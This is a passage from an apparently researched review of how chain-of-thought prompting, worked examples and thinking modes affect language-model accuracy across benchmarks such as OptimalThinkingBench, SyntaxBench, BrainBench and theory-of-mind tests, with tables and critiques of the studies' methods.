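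These two measures can differ greatly. A model with a 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt gets all 25 attempts right only 60 percent of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). Occasional errors therefore barely lower the average but greatly reduce the number of questions the model answers correctly on every attempt.

For models not trained to reason, chain of thought generally raised average accuracy, by as much as 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its effect on consistency varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 points in average accuracy and answered about 20 more questions (10.1 percent of the set) correctly every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on about 34 fewer.

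Among the reasoning models, average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly every time also fell by about 26. The prompt made reasoning models take 20 to 80 percent longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds per request.

Because o3-mini and o4-mini reason internally whichever prompt they receive, these differences show the effect of asking for more steps on top of that reasoning, not the gain over answering without reasoning. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models among the others also reasoned without being asked, and that the chain-of-thought prompt then had little effect compared with no instruction.

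The result was similar on easier questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for Qwen3 models that were already using their built-in reasoning. On simple questions, average accuracy fell from 96.7 to 96.4 percent and the reasoning traces became 10 percent longer. On hard puzzles and mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 43.2 percent. Telling the models not to overthink shortened their traces on the simple questions by 23 percent without changing accuracy.

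### One example for a model that already reasons

DeepSeek advises users not to give R1 examples. Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompts consistently made the model less accurate, and they recommend describing the problem and the required answer format instead.

*From Harm to Help* provides the most direct one-shot evidence on science questions. For every test question, the researchers found the most similar problem in a collection of 114,000 and put it in the prompt with a full reasoning trace by DeepSeek-R1. They tested five small and medium-sized reasoning models. Compared with no example, one worked example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percent on GPQA Diamond and 6 to 16 percent on AIME 2025. Three examples lowered accuracy more than one did.

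Each model answered at most ten fewer questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, so any one of these losses could be due to chance. But all five models did worse on both tests, which makes a real loss more likely. The models had plenty of good reasoning to imitate, and two of them had already learned from R1's traces.

A worked example did help when the model took notes on it before answering. In the paper's alternative method, the model compares the example with the new question and writes down which ideas carry over. It then solves the question from those notes without seeing the example's reasoning. With a further round of self-correction, this raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond above the zero-shot score by 4.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for a smaller one. On open-ended engineering and general questions, which GPT-4.1 graded, commercial models improved by at most 2.1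 points. The method also uses several model responses per question, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computing.

Even an example without reasoning may lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *SyntaxBench*, where the examples seem to contain only answers, Qwen3.6-27B had to recognise palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions). With built-in reasoning on, its accuracy was 95.5 percent with no example, 81.9 percent with one, and 88.6 percent with four. With reasoning off, one example lowered accuracy by only 2 points. This is a symbolic task, but the 13.6-point drop shows how much one example can affect a reasoning model.

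Examples can still help when they show a model which evidence to consider. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested whether models could identify patients at risk of dementia from their medical records. The score was the probability that a patient who develops the disease gets a higher risk estimate than one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Models averaged 0.552 with a plain zero-shot prompt, 0.563 with zero-shot chain of thought and 0.648 with several worked examples.

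The examples changed what the models' responses covered. With examples, Qwen3-8B's responses mentioned signs of delirium or other neurological problems in 80 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent without them. There is no agreed formula for predicting dementia, but the same few kinds of evidence matter for every patient.

The best prompt also varies by model. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt on seven open-weight reasoning models, using four tests of science, mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemma 4 26B had the best overall result with a zero-shot prompt, and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B came close with few-shot chain of thought.

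In the researchers' first version of TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, the correct option was A in all 500 questions. After they shuffled the options, always choosing A would have scored only 23.8 percent. Gemma 4 26B did best on the corrected test, scoring 69.8 percent with few-shot examples. The prompts for this test asked only for the answer, so the result isn't evidence that written steps helped.

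### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before their response, and a non-thinking mode, in which they respond without one. Comparing the two modes of one model is better evidence about reasoning than comparing two models, which may differ in size, training data and much else. But it still doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. *SyntaxBench* points out that the modes can also differ in prompt format, output length and, for some models, training data.

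*HyperThink* (2026) notes that a response in non-thinking mode can still contain a step-by-step solution. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 196 reflective tokens in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking responses to GPQA Diamond, and none in those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Comparing the two modes can therefore understate the value of reasoning. Users can't switch reasoning off in the current flagship models, so outside researchers have to use other models for these comparisons.

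#### Simple questions and hard puzzles

OptimalThinkingBench has one set of simple questions from 72 subjects, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is, and one set of hard logic, algorithm and mathematics problems. The table shows four of the models that took both sets in both modes:

| Accuracy (%) | Simple, thinking off | Simple, thinking on | Hard, thinking off | Hard, thinking on |
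|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

Much of the contrast comes from how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that reasoning helps mainly with symbolic tasks. They kept a general question only if Llama 4 Maverick answered it correctly eight times out of eight, which left other models little room to improve. They kept a hard task only if a small model with thinking on beat a much larger one with thinking off by more than 10 points. The benchmark has no hard non-symbolic questions, where reasoning might also help.

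All four models in the table improved with thinking, although Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that thinking models often write hundreds of tokens on simple questions without improving. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 4.1 to 1.9 percent. Thinking took an average of about 1,600 tokens per question. Models wrote more on engineering and economics than on history, but the subjects with longer traces didn't show significantly larger improvements.

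#### Common sense

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that people find easy but that can lead models to an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to get there. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's zero-shot accuracy from 70.7 to 74.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3 percent.

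The effect seemed to depend on the kind of question. On questions about what someone means or intends, thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 33.3. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions that invite a mistake about physics, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 20 points on questions with ambiguous wording. Tang suggests that a model's first idea is sometimes right and that further thinking leads the model to abandon it.

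However, each kind had only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but counts 300 responses per model, and the scores fit three runs. A change of 26.7 points would then be four responses out of 15, which could come from two questions. The overall improvements of about 3 points are also too small to be convincing with 100 questions. Both models date from early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

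Thinking doesn't help if the model never makes the relevant check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources, some of which contained statistics that arithmetic could show to be impossible. With thinking on or off, every model scored those sources within 0.03 of sources with valid statistics.

#### Other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of it. HiToM has stories in which characters move objects and mislead each other, and questions such as where one character thinks another believes an object is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, intentions and beliefs.

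| Change in accuracy with reasoning (points) | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model, thinking switched on** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.7 | −5.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| **Different models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | −14.5 | −3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 14.0 | −0.5 | 2.1 |

Reasoning was associated with higher scores on ToMBench and lower scores on ToMATO in every comparison. Only the two Qwen3 rows provide much evidence about whether reasoning caused these differences. The GPT rows are weaker evidence because o3 and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but one scored far above GPT-4o on HiToM and the other scored below it.

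Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation itself harms social reasoning. On HiToM, most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses were about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent, compared with 55.8 percent without thinking.

A limit on output length could explain much of this. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, on every model that allowed it. Some of the long wrong responses may have reached the cap before giving an answer. If so, stopping the thinking early would help by leaving room for the answer. Raising the cap would show how much of the loss it caused.

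The loss on ToMATO was smaller and is also uncertain. Qwen3-32B scored 72.8 percent with thinking limited to 1,000 tokens and 73.2 percent without thinking, so thinking seems to have made little difference to this model's understanding of conversations.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting worked better on HiToM. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5 to 72.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B's score in non-thinking mode from 52.5 to 64.7 percent. HiToM is semi-symbolic, because each character's beliefs follow largely from what that character saw and heard, and a model can write this down step by step. Qwen3-32B's thinking and non-thinking modes succeeded on partly different questions. On the HiToM questions with the most layers of belief, the model answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without it.
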